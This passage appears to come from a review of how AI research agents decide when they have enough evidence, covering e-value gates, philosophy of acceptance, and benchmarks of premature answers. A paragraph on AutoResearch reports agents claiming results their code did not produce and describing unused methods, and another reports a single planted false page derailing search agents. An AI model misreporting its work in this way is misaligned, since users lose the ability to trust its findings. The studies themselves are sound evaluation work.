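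With this freedom, the agent may need more evidence. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a limit of 20 is stricter than necessary if the agent commits to a maximum number of looks. The agent could then use a lower limit, but it might lose the guarantee if it continued past that maximum. The extra evidence needed with a limit of 20 may be small, since *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice.

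The guarantee also covers only the chosen null hypothesis. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses two running totals to decide when a model should stop reasoning, one for committing to an answer and one for abstaining. Its null hypothesis is that a signal from the model's reasoning shows no systematic drift towards stopping. The method limits false alarms about drift in that signal, but a model can drift steadily towards a wrong answer.

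### POPPER, an agent that uses e-values

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a gate from e-values. Their system, POPPER, tests a hypothesis such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", an immune signal. The null hypothesis is that it doesn't. The system works in rounds:

1. One agent proposes an experiment whose own null hypothesis must be true if the main one is. It sees the names of the columns in each dataset but none of the data.
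2. Another model checks that the experiment is relevant and rejects it if it isn't.
3. A second agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the total.
5. If the total reaches 10, for a target error rate of 10%, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it tries another experiment until it reaches a fixed limit.

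In the published example, the conversion works out as *e* = 1/(2√*p*). The first experiment on ZAP70 gave a p-value of 1, so the total fell to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no p-value and seems to have halved the total. The fourth gave 0.00047, which raised the total to 30.78. Finding nothing in the first experiment counted against the hypothesis. The analysts of Iraq's weapons failed to allow for this kind of evidence.

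To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that any relationship in it disappeared. They used two sets of hypotheses about genes and a third, DiscoveryBench, that covers fields such as sociology and economics. The table shows how often each version accepted a hypothesis on the shuffled data, against a target of 10%.

| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
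|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Combining p-values by a standard method (Fisher's) | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| Likelihood ratios estimated by a language model | 15.2% | 1.6% | 18.0% |

On the real data, POPPER accepted between 58% and 64% of the hypotheses that the researchers counted as true. Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians did about as well on the interleukin-2 hypotheses but took almost ten times as long. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a substantial difference.

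The results for the relevance check matter most for other research agents. Suppose POPPER tested the outbreak hypothesis by asking whether recorded infections rose in March. They did, so the p-value would be tiny and the system would accept an outbreak. But infections can also rise without an outbreak, so the experiment breaks the requirement in step 1. E-value calculations cannot correct this error, so the relevance checker has to detect it. POPPER's checker was somewhat lenient, rating 85% of sampled experiments as strongly implied by the main hypothesis, compared with 77% for human raters.

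The guarantee also depends on valid p-values, and agents often get these wrong. When Huang and colleagues analysed POPPER's failures, 36% involved misinterpreted p-values, more than any other type of error. POPPER's false positive rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses was 78% when it used Claude Haiku 3.5 instead of the stronger Claude Sonnet 3.5. Both models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but anyone relying on the guarantee still has to test for them. P-Bench, a set of statistical problems in *Fisher-R1* (2026), is designed for this.

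### Who decides what counts as enough?

Mathematics can keep an error rate at 5%, but somebody has to decide that 5% is acceptable. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this is an ethical decision. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

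The hospital example works the same way. Suppose the infections are on a ward for transplant patients, and wrongly ruling out an outbreak loses the equivalent of 1,000 hours rather than 100. The evidence and the probabilities are the same, and the new test is still the best answer. But the expected loss from giving that answer rises from 12 hours to about 61, so the 15-hour check is now worth doing, though it wasn't before.

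Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a scientist has to say whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate monkeys but too weak for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. No single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis can suit both. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the vet and the doctor can each decide whether it is high enough, given the harm a mistake would do.

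Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 88% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 88%, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including that it bore no resemblance to science as people know it. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws, without a probability for each. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* later defended Rudner's conclusion on practical grounds for scientists who advise policy makers. One reason is that advisers often have to put their findings into words. An adviser who has to choose between "likely" and "very likely" for a probability near the boundary should consider which mistake would be worse.

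Jeffrey has the better argument about what a research agent should tell its readers. The managers know the consequences of closing a ward and the agent may not, so "88% new test, 5% outbreak" is more useful to them than "the cause was the new test". But the agent still needs to know how bad a mistake would be to decide whether 88% is good enough to report or whether to search for another 15 hours. If nobody tells it, it will in effect assume an answer.

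### What open-ended research lacks

All these methods need a list of hypotheses, and Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the hypotheses on that list. Suppose the agent's list had also included a faulty batch of the new test that gives false positives, with a starting probability of 10% and the other probabilities reduced in proportion. A faulty batch would explain the lack of a rise nearby and the date of the test change as well as a more sensitive test would, so its likelihoods are also 0.9 and 0.9. The probability that the cause was a more sensitive test then falls from 88% to 66%, and a faulty batch comes second at 25%.

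A perfect check would now be worth 34 hours instead of 12, so the agent should run the 15-hour check it rejected before. The shorter list made the agent too confident and too quick to stop, even though its calculations were correct. It could reserve some probability for "something else", but it would have to guess how much, and how likely the evidence would be under causes it hadn't thought of.

The methods also need likelihoods. Wald's projectile tests could supply them because the Navy fired the same two designs repeatedly. Nobody has counted how often a laboratory changes its test in the month when an outbreak begins, so the 0.1 in the hospital example is a guess. If many laboratories introduce new tests in March, 0.3 might be more realistic for both the outbreak and the reporting rule. With the original three explanations, the probability that the new test is responsible would then be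 71%, and the 15-hour check would again be worth doing.

An agent could ask a language model for the likelihoods, as Huang and colleagues did in one version of POPPER. That version accepted 1.6% of false hypotheses on one set and 18% on another, so it was not consistently too strict or too lenient. An agent that has only guesses can repeat the calculation with other plausible values. In the hospital example, the new test remains the best answer each time, but whether to stop searching depends on the values used.

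## How often do AI agents commit too early?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models reached conclusions before they had enough evidence in 11% to more than 99% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the instructions. Because the rates vary so much and developers have released newer models than most of those tested, comparisons within an experiment, such as the same agent with and without one misleading page, are more informative than the rates themselves.

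### Questions with the right answer removed

A simple test is to give a model a multiple-choice question with no correct option. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) took questions from two medical exam collections and deleted the correct option from half of them. They told five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1) to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. When the correct option was missing, the models still chose one of the others about 70% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so least often, at 55% and 53% on the two collections, and Claude Opus 4.7 most often, at 81% and 82%.

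The models were willing to accept a poor answer, but doing so is not quite premature closure, because no further evidence could have made any of the options right. The models also had some reason to expect a correct option, since exam questions nearly always have one.

The second, more realistic test used 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of conversations about health. AI judges decided whether each model gave specific guidance when it should have asked for more information, admitted uncertainty or sent the person to a doctor. On average the models made this mistake on 30% of the questions, but the rate depended heavily on how dangerous the situation sounded. When important information was missing, the average was 19% if the question sounded urgent and 81% if nothing sounded dangerous. For example, when a patient described recurrent hand tremors with little context, Grok 3 replied with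 a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice.

These models did worst on questions that don't sound like emergencies. Research agents may mostly face such questions. A manager's question about infection figures, for example, rarely sounds like an emergency.

The models did even worse on 191 questions that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers, with an average failure rate of 78%. When one question described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 wrote the notes. This looks more like following instructions than premature closure, since the evidence for appendicitis was already strong.

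### When evidence arrives one piece at a time

Feng and colleagues measured timing more directly with MedEVM, their test of step-by-step medical cases. They told the models to wait until the evidence excluded all but one diagnosis, then answer immediately. On average, this sufficiency point comes at the 21st of about 26 observations. The table shows the results for five of the nine models.

| Model | Answered too early | Answered on time | Answered late | Never answered |
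|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 38% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41% | 43% | 6% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25% | 27% | 11% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17% | 44% | 8% | 31% |

Each of the nine models answered on time in fewer than half of the cases. Models that answered early in fewer cases tended to leave more cases unanswered. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in only 11% of cases but never answered in 60%, although there was always enough evidence by the end.

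The exact rates are uncertain, partly because some early answers came only a turn or two before the sufficiency point. If answers within two turns of that point count as on time, Qwen3-8B's early rate barely changes (96%), but Qwen3.6-27B's falls from 41% to 29%. Results also varied between experiments, with Kimi K2.6 answering early in 17% of cases in the first and 50% in the second, so the set-up may matter as much as the choice of model.

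*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with real hospital notes. The study divided 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital into up to five sections, such as presenting symptoms and psychiatric history. Psychiatrists marked the first section at which a diagnosis was justified. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then received the sections in order.

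When the instructions asked only for a diagnosis, the models made most of their diagnoses before the point the psychiatrists had marked. After reading only the first section, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in about a quarter of the cases that needed it, and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than half. Early diagnoses were less accurate than those made on time. Part of that gap may be because the models stopped early on harder cases, but it still suggests that they were not just reaching the right diagnosis from less information, as an expert might.

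### Does more reasoning help?

Many models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out a long chain of thought before they respond. When Feng and colleagues switched it on in seven of their models, the share of early answers rose to between 94.1% and 99.7%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that share rose from 25% to 97%, and the share of its answers that were correct fell from 71% to 29%. Accuracy also fell in five other models. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which already answered almost everything early and was right only 11% of the time in either mode.

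Even with two turns of leeway, between 86% and 98% of the answers still count as early, so the result does not depend on exactly where the sufficiency point lies. However, all seven models came from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. When Presacan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason, its diagnoses became more accurate, but it did not reliably get better at recognising when it should abstain.

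### Does the order of the evidence matter?

In Al Essa and colleagues' experiment with medical students, a misleading clue reduced accuracy more at the beginning of a case than at the end. Feng and colleagues tested whether order also affects language models by shuffling only the observations before the sufficiency point. This changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, meaning that the model either gave a different diagnosis or answered in one version but not the other.

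Not all of this is an effect of order. When the researchers kept the order but changed which letter stood for which diagnosis, which carries no medical information, 10% to 29% of the models' outcomes still changed.

When runs lasted until the sufficiency point in both orders, the model had seen the same evidence either way, and the outcomes differed much less often, by 4% to 21%. This suggests that order matters largely because it affects when a model stops. A model that reads the news story about the hospital first may stop before it reaches the laboratory's records.

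Misleading evidence also affected the models' diagnoses after the sufficiency point. The researchers added misleading findings to 318 cases and compared strong ones with weak ones. In one case, a patient had hearing loss from a ball of fungus in the middle ear, and the added test result pointed to a build-up of fluid. Strong misleading findings reduced accuracy by up to 27 percentage points when they came early in the case. When they came after the sufficiency point, the share of cases in which the models ranked the correct diagnosis first still fell by 4 to 18 points.

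### What one false page can do

The models in the medical tests received their evidence in a fixed order, but *DRNoise* (2026) tested agents that had to search for evidence. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent had to find out which supplier held a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No page stated the answer, so the agent had to combine certificate records with delivery records. Two separate sets of records led to the same supplier.

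The researchers then added one page that directly stated a wrong answer, such as a short trade-publication review naming a different supplier. All the true records remained available.

| Model | Accuracy without the false page | Accuracy with it | Right answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
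| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 6% | 61% |

The four models that did well without the false page lost between 66 and 88 percentage points of accuracy with it. Qwen3-32B lost only seven, but its accuracy was already low without the page. MiroFlow, another agent program using GPT-5.4, fell from 70% to 22%, so the drop was not specific to one program.

A false page could mislead GPT-5.4 even when its source had little authority. An official-looking audit report misled the model on 83% of the tasks it had previously solved, about as often as the trade review did. A hedged post on an anonymous forum misled it on 54%.

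GPT-5.4 made an average of 4.5 searches when the false page was present, down from 7.1 without it. It found a complete set of records in 16% of runs, down from 45%, although it found at least one true record in every run. When given all the records at once, along with the false page, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. It could usually reconcile the evidence but stopped searching before collecting all of it.

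Early stopping does not explain every failure. In two of the three transcripts examined closely, the agent had already seen records that refuted the false claim but repeated it anyway. A rule that only made those agents search longer would not have helped.

The tasks also give the false page an advantage, because the agent can find the wrong answer in one step but needs several to work out the right one. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a page that stated the right answer, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page present rose from 12% to 63%. Pages on the real web often state the right answer, so a single false page would probably do less damage there. But the hospital's question resembles the harder version, because a news story attributes the rise to an outbreak and no page states the real cause, a new laboratory test that doubled the count.

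### Why a larger budget may not help

Developers might try to solve this by letting the agent make more searches. *DRNoise* includes a mathematical result that explains why this can fail. Suppose an agent has found a false claim and needs *m* checks to refute it. Before each check it stops with probability *s*, and if it stops, it repeats the false claim. It completes all the checks with probability (1 − *s*)ᵐ, so it gives the false answer with probability:

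1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ

If the agent has a 10% chance of stopping before each of five checks, it gives the false answer 41% of the time. Raising its limit from 20 searches to 200 makes no difference, because it stops before reaching the limit. Halving the chance of stopping to 5% reduces the error rate to 23%.

This calculation assumes that every check succeeds on the first attempt. If each search succeeds only with probability *p*, the agent may need several attempts per check, and it could stop before each one. With an unlimited budget, its chance of completing a given check before it stops is (1 − *s*)*p* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*). For *s* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, that is about 82%. The chance of completing all five checks is then 37%, so the error rate rises to 63%. Better searches would therefore reduce errors even if the agent's tendency to stop stayed the same.

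The result proves that an agent can have perfect accuracy without a false page and still fail this often with one, but not that every agent will. A real agent might become more careful as it finds conflicting records, or distrust the false page from the start. *DRNoise* did not estimate *s* or *m* for any of the models, so 41% is only an illustration.

### What agents do when they can search for longer

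SeekBench, a test by Shao and colleagues, covers 28,493 runs by search agents on seven sets of questions. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, an ordinary small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered without finding clear and sufficient evidence in 63% of runs. This fell to 51% when its instructions included a few worked examples, and was 35% for agents trained to search by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. But the trained agents were more likely to find good evidence and then not answer (8.5% of runs, compared with 3% for the ordinary model).

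A later paper, *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), quotes a SeekBench figure of 76.5% for trained agents, more than twice the earlier 35%. Shao and colleagues have since retitled their paper and revised its abstract, so the higher figure may reflect a change in method. Until someone reconciles the two figures, the 35% is more useful for comparing the agents in the first version than for estimating how often trained agents answer too early.

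Liu and colleagues tested newer agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on updating the user guides of real software projects. They examined 1,267 submissions and used the transcripts to trace the causes of the problems. In 33% of submissions, the agent had missed decisive evidence and made a plausible assumption instead. In 30%, it had stopped at the first page that seemed to need editing and left other affected pages out of date. In 27%, it had settled too early on a narrow reading of the task. A submission could have more than one of these faults.

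Like the reviews of doctors' mistakes, these figures lack a good comparison group. Only 1.3% of the submissions had no important defect, which is too few to show how often agents stopped just as early and did well. Still, it is worrying that the agents put in hardly any more effort on difficult tasks than on easy ones (the correlations were about 0.03). An agent that could tell when its evidence was incomplete should work longer when the evidence is harder to find.

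The length of a run also did not reveal its faults, because an agent could stop investigating early and then spend many steps writing and polishing an incomplete account.

Models also differ in what they do after finding the paper they need. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,011 multiple-choice questions about scientific papers. Each agent started from one paper and had to follow citations to one or two others that contained the answer. On questions that required a single paper, GPT-5.3 Codex answered immediately after reading that paper 47% of the time. Claude and GLM models almost always wrote themselves a note before answering. In 61% to 89% of cases, several others, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemini 3 Flash, kept reading after they had found the paper.

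GPT-5.3 Codex answered quickly and still got 83% of the questions right overall, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 41% and 60% for the models that kept reading. But answering early hurt it on questions that required two papers. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 had answered prematurely in 34% to 44% of the two-paper questions they got wrong. Gemini 3 Pro was less prone to either answering early or continuing to read, and it did best, with 89% correct.

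A model's family only roughly predicts its behaviour. Gemini 3 Flash scored 55%, and 28% of its runs reached their text limit before giving an answer.

A finished report may not reveal that the agent stopped too early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of models and agent software on 100 research tasks based on published science. Some agents reported results that their own code did not produce, or described methods they never used. The paper concludes that agents do not reliably check what they write against their findings, or revise it when it doesn't hold up. The same kinds of failure appeared in all eight combinations. However, the researchers are less confident in failure labels that require judging an agent's thinking than in those they can verify from its files.

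### Do models look for evidence against their ideas?

An agent can search for a long time and still consider only one answer. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, but that set fits both the guess and the real rule, which was any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess was wrong, because the answer would still be yes even though the set doesn't fit the guess.

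Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar puzzles to mostly older models. They tested some models both with and without reasoning mode, making eleven configurations in total. All eleven proposed more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it. The configurations that tried more contradictory tests tended to discover the rule more often.

Reasoning mode again improved the models' answers but did not make the models more likely to question them. It raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, but the ratio of contradictory to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

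Choosing a test that fits the guess isn't always a sign of bias, because such a test can refute the guess if the hidden rule is narrower. The hidden rules in this experiment were generally broad, so tests that didn't fit the guess were usually more useful. In the hospital case, searching for "hospital outbreak source" could in principle turn up evidence against an outbreak, but asking when the laboratory changed its test is much more likely to do so.

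### How much do better instructions help?

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model to be more careful. Four of the studies tried this.

| Study | Instruction | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Handler and colleagues | Abstain, ask for more information or refer the patient when appropriate | Models chose an option when none was right 48% of the time, down from 70% |
| Presacan and colleagues | Diagnose only when the evidence is sufficient | Fewer early diagnoses, but many missed ones |
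| *DRNoise* | Verify the evidence | GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false page rose from 12% to 28% |
| *DRNoise* | Verify, and distinguish summaries from underlying records | Its accuracy rose from 12% to 64% or 67%, depending on the wording |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | Try opposites, or look for two complementary rules | Models in reasoning mode found the rule 56% of the time, up from 42% |

An instruction can make a model more reluctant to answer without making it better at recognising when it has enough evidence. Presacan and colleagues found signs of this when they gave models the complete notes and allowed them to abstain. Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases where the psychiatrists thought there wasn't enough evidence. Mistral 3.1 did so less often, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the cases it should have diagnosed.

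Handler and colleagues report more encouraging results. Their instruction reduced unjustified answers, and four of the five models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on questions that had a right answer. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the answerable ones. The gains on the health conversations were smaller, between four and eight points, and even with the instruction the models failed on 65% of the questions that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers.

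Specific instructions worked best in *DRNoise*, as specific checklists did for doctors. But whoever wrote the instructions knew that the trap would be a misleading summary. The hospital's managers could tell their agent to check for a new laboratory test only if they had already thought of that explanation.

The same instruction can also help one model and harm another. In the Wason game, asking for two complementary rules helped every model in reasoning mode, but without reasoning mode it reduced the average success rate from 19% to 13%.

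Asking an agent how confident it is may not help much either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Estimates made before the agents began separated successes from failures better than estimates from an ordinary review of the finished work. Asking the agents to look for bugs gave the most realistic estimates.

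### Why do they stop too early?

Missing knowledge is one possible cause of early commitment, as it was for doctors, but models in two tests usually knew enough to answer correctly once they had the evidence. When the models in MedEVM reached the sufficiency point, they gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of between 70% and 86%. GPT-5.4 could answer nearly all the *DRNoise* questions when it was given every record.

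This argument is weaker for open-ended research. Feng and colleagues could take this measurement only in runs that had not ended, and their test supplied both the possible diagnoses and the evidence. The hospital's agent can look for the date only if its knowledge includes the fact that laboratories change their tests. Existing knowledge can also narrow an agent's search. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study suggesting that, on established tests, leading agents mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had. Their performance fell sharply when they needed information beyond their existing knowledge.

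Training may also encourage early answers. If a test gives no marks for either a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A random guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that rewards based only on the final result teach agents shortcuts instead of careful investigation.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the first version of SeekBench, the agents trained by reinforcement learning answered without good evidence less often than the ordinary model. However, they supported a smaller share of their reasoning steps with evidence they had found than the model with worked examples did. None of these studies trained the same model under different rewards to see whether that changed when it answered, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

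There is stronger evidence that deciding when to answer is a separate ability. Reasoning mode made DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer far earlier on the same cases, though it presumably knew just as much medicine. Feng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose when they blocked answers until the evidence was sufficient.

Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest example of a model that knew enough to answer well but timed its answers badly. It got only 34% of the MedEVM cases right, compared with 51% for Qwen3-32B in the same experiment. It was right in about 85% of the cases it answered, but it lost most of its marks by never answering the rest. Telling it to wait for more evidence would probably have lowered its score.

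## How can an agent tell what it has not yet found?

Unlike the researchers who built MedEVM, a research agent on the open web never sees the complete case, so it has to estimate its coverage, the share of relevant questions or facts for which it has found evidence. It can list the questions in advance and tick them off, check whether new searches still return new documents, or estimate statistically how much it hasn't seen.

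### What agents miss when they must find everything

Google's *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 900 questions, many of which have a list as the answer. One asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. An answer is fully correct only if it contains every right item and no wrong ones. The agent therefore has to judge whether there are any qualifying countries it hasn't found.

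The best agent, Gemini Deep Research, gave fully correct answers to 66% of the questions. About 10% of its answers contained no correct items, another 10% contained every correct item plus some wrong ones, and the remaining 14% or so were incomplete lists. Making such an agent search longer might complete some lists but add wrong items to others.

Newer models do much better. In July 2026, the tracker LLM Reference listed a *DeepSearchQA* F1 score of 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, compared with 82 for the Gemini agent in the original paper. F1 combines the share of all correct items that the agent found with the share of its submitted items that were correct. More searching also helped. In OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* tests, where models read only search excerpts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave complete answers to 45% of questions with one search turn, 67% with five and 75% with 25.

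In one of OpenRouter's example runs, the agent had to find the universities that appeared in three rankings. It named Harvard and Yale but missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. It had never searched separately for the ranking of US universities.

Searching large document collections is harder still. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested whether agents could find, for example, every medical paper that reports a particular drug reaction. When the agents only had to classify 100 documents, their average F1 was about 93%. When they had to search collections of thousands of documents, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64%. Two GPT-6 agents found 63% and 70% of the relevant documents, and they rarely reported that their results might be incomplete, even after reviewing less than half of a collection.

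### Listing the questions in advance

A written list of sub-questions might have revealed the missing university ranking. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that scientists can run on their own computers. The assistant's deep research agent keeps its plan as a data structure, in which each sub-question has notes, references and a status of open, resolved or unresolvable. The agent picks an open sub-question, searches, reads, takes notes and updates the status. It can add sub-questions as it learns more, and it stops when none are open or its budget runs out. In an earlier version without an explicit plan, the model fell into repetitive tool calls.

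The hospital's agent might have a plan like this:

| Sub-question | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did nearby hospitals see a rise? | Resolved | They saw none |
| When did the laboratory change its test? | Resolved | 1 March |
| Did more patients have symptoms? | Open | None yet |
| When did staff begin to follow the new reporting rule? | Unresolvable | Nobody kept a record |

The agent can't conclude yet because one sub-question is still open. When it does conclude, it can tell the managers what it failed to establish.

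An agent could finish early by marking difficult questions as unresolvable. MuninAI's reading tool makes this harder to do by accident. It returns one code if it read a document and the answer wasn't there, and other codes if it couldn't read the document, couldn't obtain it, or the document was outside the part of the collection the user had selected. Only the first code is evidence about the answer. In one DeepSearchQA run, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data it needed, reported that it couldn't open the file, and stopped with the question still open.

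An agent can also lose relevant papers between searching and reading. MuninAI's agent retrieves about 100 candidates and selects 25 to 30 to read in full. If it wrongly discards a paper, the user sees the same result as if the collection had never contained it. Fischer and colleagues therefore set the screening step to keep doubtful papers and log a reason for each discard.

MuninAI as a whole raised a model's accuracy on 199 literature questions from 39% to 87%, but that comparison doesn't show how much the plan contributed. A plan also measures coverage only of the questions it lists, so the hospital's agent could resolve all four sub-questions without asking whether a batch of tests was faulty.

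### Writing the completion criteria first

Salesforce tested a more demanding version of this approach in *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The system writes an outline of sub-questions before it searches, then reviews the outline for gaps and vague questions. Choubey and colleagues delay the search because early results can pull the research towards whatever is easiest to find, as the news story did with the hospital's agent.

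A planner then turns the outline into research steps and records which steps need the results of others. Independent steps run in parallel, and each agent sees only the earlier results it needs. After each batch, the planner compares the findings with the outline and can add or change steps, for a fixed number of rounds.

Before an agent starts a step, it writes down what it must find to finish. In one example, the step is to collect official projections of Japan's elderly population. The agent must find the number of people aged 65 and over and their share of the population in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050, and the growth rate for each decade. The figures must come from three named organisations, and the agent must note any disagreements between them. It keeps searching until it judges that it has met these criteria.

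These criteria are specific enough for someone else to check. But they rule out academic papers and news reports, which shows how criteria can narrow a search too far. If the hospital's agent wrote "use only outbreak reports from public health agencies", it would exclude the laboratory's records before it began searching.

Choubey and colleagues tested the system on sales reports about 10 customer accounts, covering topics such as each customer's goals and competitors. They scored each report's answers to 124 questions, which three account executives had helped choose, from 1 to 5. Answers that scored at least 4 counted as "highly actionable". They then removed parts of the system, keeping GPT-4.1 as the model throughout.

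| Version | Highly actionable answers | Public searches | Internal searches | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.1% | 327 | 90 | 47 |
| Steps run one at a time, with all earlier results | 76.4% | 368 | 112 | 222 |
| No completion criteria | 73.7% | 224 | 64 | 43 |
| No review of the outline | 70.8% | 216 | 65 | 42 |
| No outline | 67.3% | 198 | 57 | 40 |

The last three versions seem to remove the parts cumulatively, since the paper describes the loss from removing the completion criteria as the largest. If so, the criteria account for 8.4 percentage points of the loss, the review for 2.9 and the outline for 3.5.

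However, the version without criteria also made 31% fewer searches. The criteria may have helped by directing the agents to specific gaps, or just by making them search longer, in which case an instruction to make another hundred searches might have worked equally well. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no control that made as many searches as the full system but without the criteria.

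The version that ran one step at a time made the most searches but scored below the full system, which suggests that more searching doesn't guarantee a better report. But it also gave each agent all the earlier results to read, and that may have lowered its score.

The results may not carry over to other research either. Ten accounts is a small sample, and the main score is based on how specific and usable the answers are, with no separate check of whether they are true. The sales reports also follow a fixed template that specifies much of what to cover. The system scored 53.4 with GPT-5.1 on DeepResearch Bench, a public test without such a template, while GPT-5.1 with ordinary web search scored 51.5.

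### Watching for new documents

An agent can also judge coverage by what its searches return. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) tracked seven agents across three sets of questions. Most agents found the bulk of their relevant documents in the first few rounds, then kept retrieving pages they had already seen.

The researchers added a controller, a language model that watches the agent and receives four measurements after each round:

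- **Novelty:** the share of the retrieved documents that are new to the run.
- **Coverage:** the share of the question's criteria for which the agent has evidence, with half a point for partial evidence.
- **Query similarity:** how closely the latest query resembles the one before it.
- **Relevance:** how closely the latest query resembles the original question.

The controller then chooses one of three actions.

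| Action | When the controller should choose it |
|---|---|
| Continue | Searches still bring a fair share of new documents |
| Intervene | Novelty has fallen and stayed low, especially if queries are repetitive or criteria remain uncovered, or the queries have drifted off the question |
| Stop | Novelty has been near zero for many rounds, and several well-spaced interventions have failed to raise it |

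The instructions deliberately give no numerical thresholds. When the controller intervenes, another call to a language model criticises the search so far and writes a substantially different query.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of documents, the controller raised the agents' accuracy by an average of three percentage points and reduced searches by 14 per question. Tongyi DeepResearch gained the most, with accuracy rising from 38% to 48% and searches falling from 78 to 34. AgentCPM-Report, which tended to stop too early, searched more under the controller and found more relevant documents, but its accuracy hardly changed.

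Unlike in the Salesforce experiment, more searching can't explain the average gain. A stronger model might explain part of it, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the new queries and several agents used much smaller models. But two agents that already ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gained more than three points each, so the controller itself probably helped.

Soudani and colleagues also found that measuring coverage generally helped on BrowseComp-Plus, where the questions state their own criteria. For the other two sets of questions, a language model had to write the criteria, and the controller did better without them. On a set of legal questions, for example, Tongyi found 50% of the relevant documents in 14 searches when the controller used the checklist of criteria, and 57% in 23 searches when it didn't. A checklist that is too short or too easy to satisfy can evidently lead an agent to stop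 early.

The controller made mistakes of its own. In one run, the agent had essentially found the answer, a short film called *Lipstick*, and was making a last check when the controller stopped it because the search was returning nothing new. The final response never named the film. In another run, the agent spent about 30 rounds looking for a fact that the collection didn't contain.

### Estimating the unseen part

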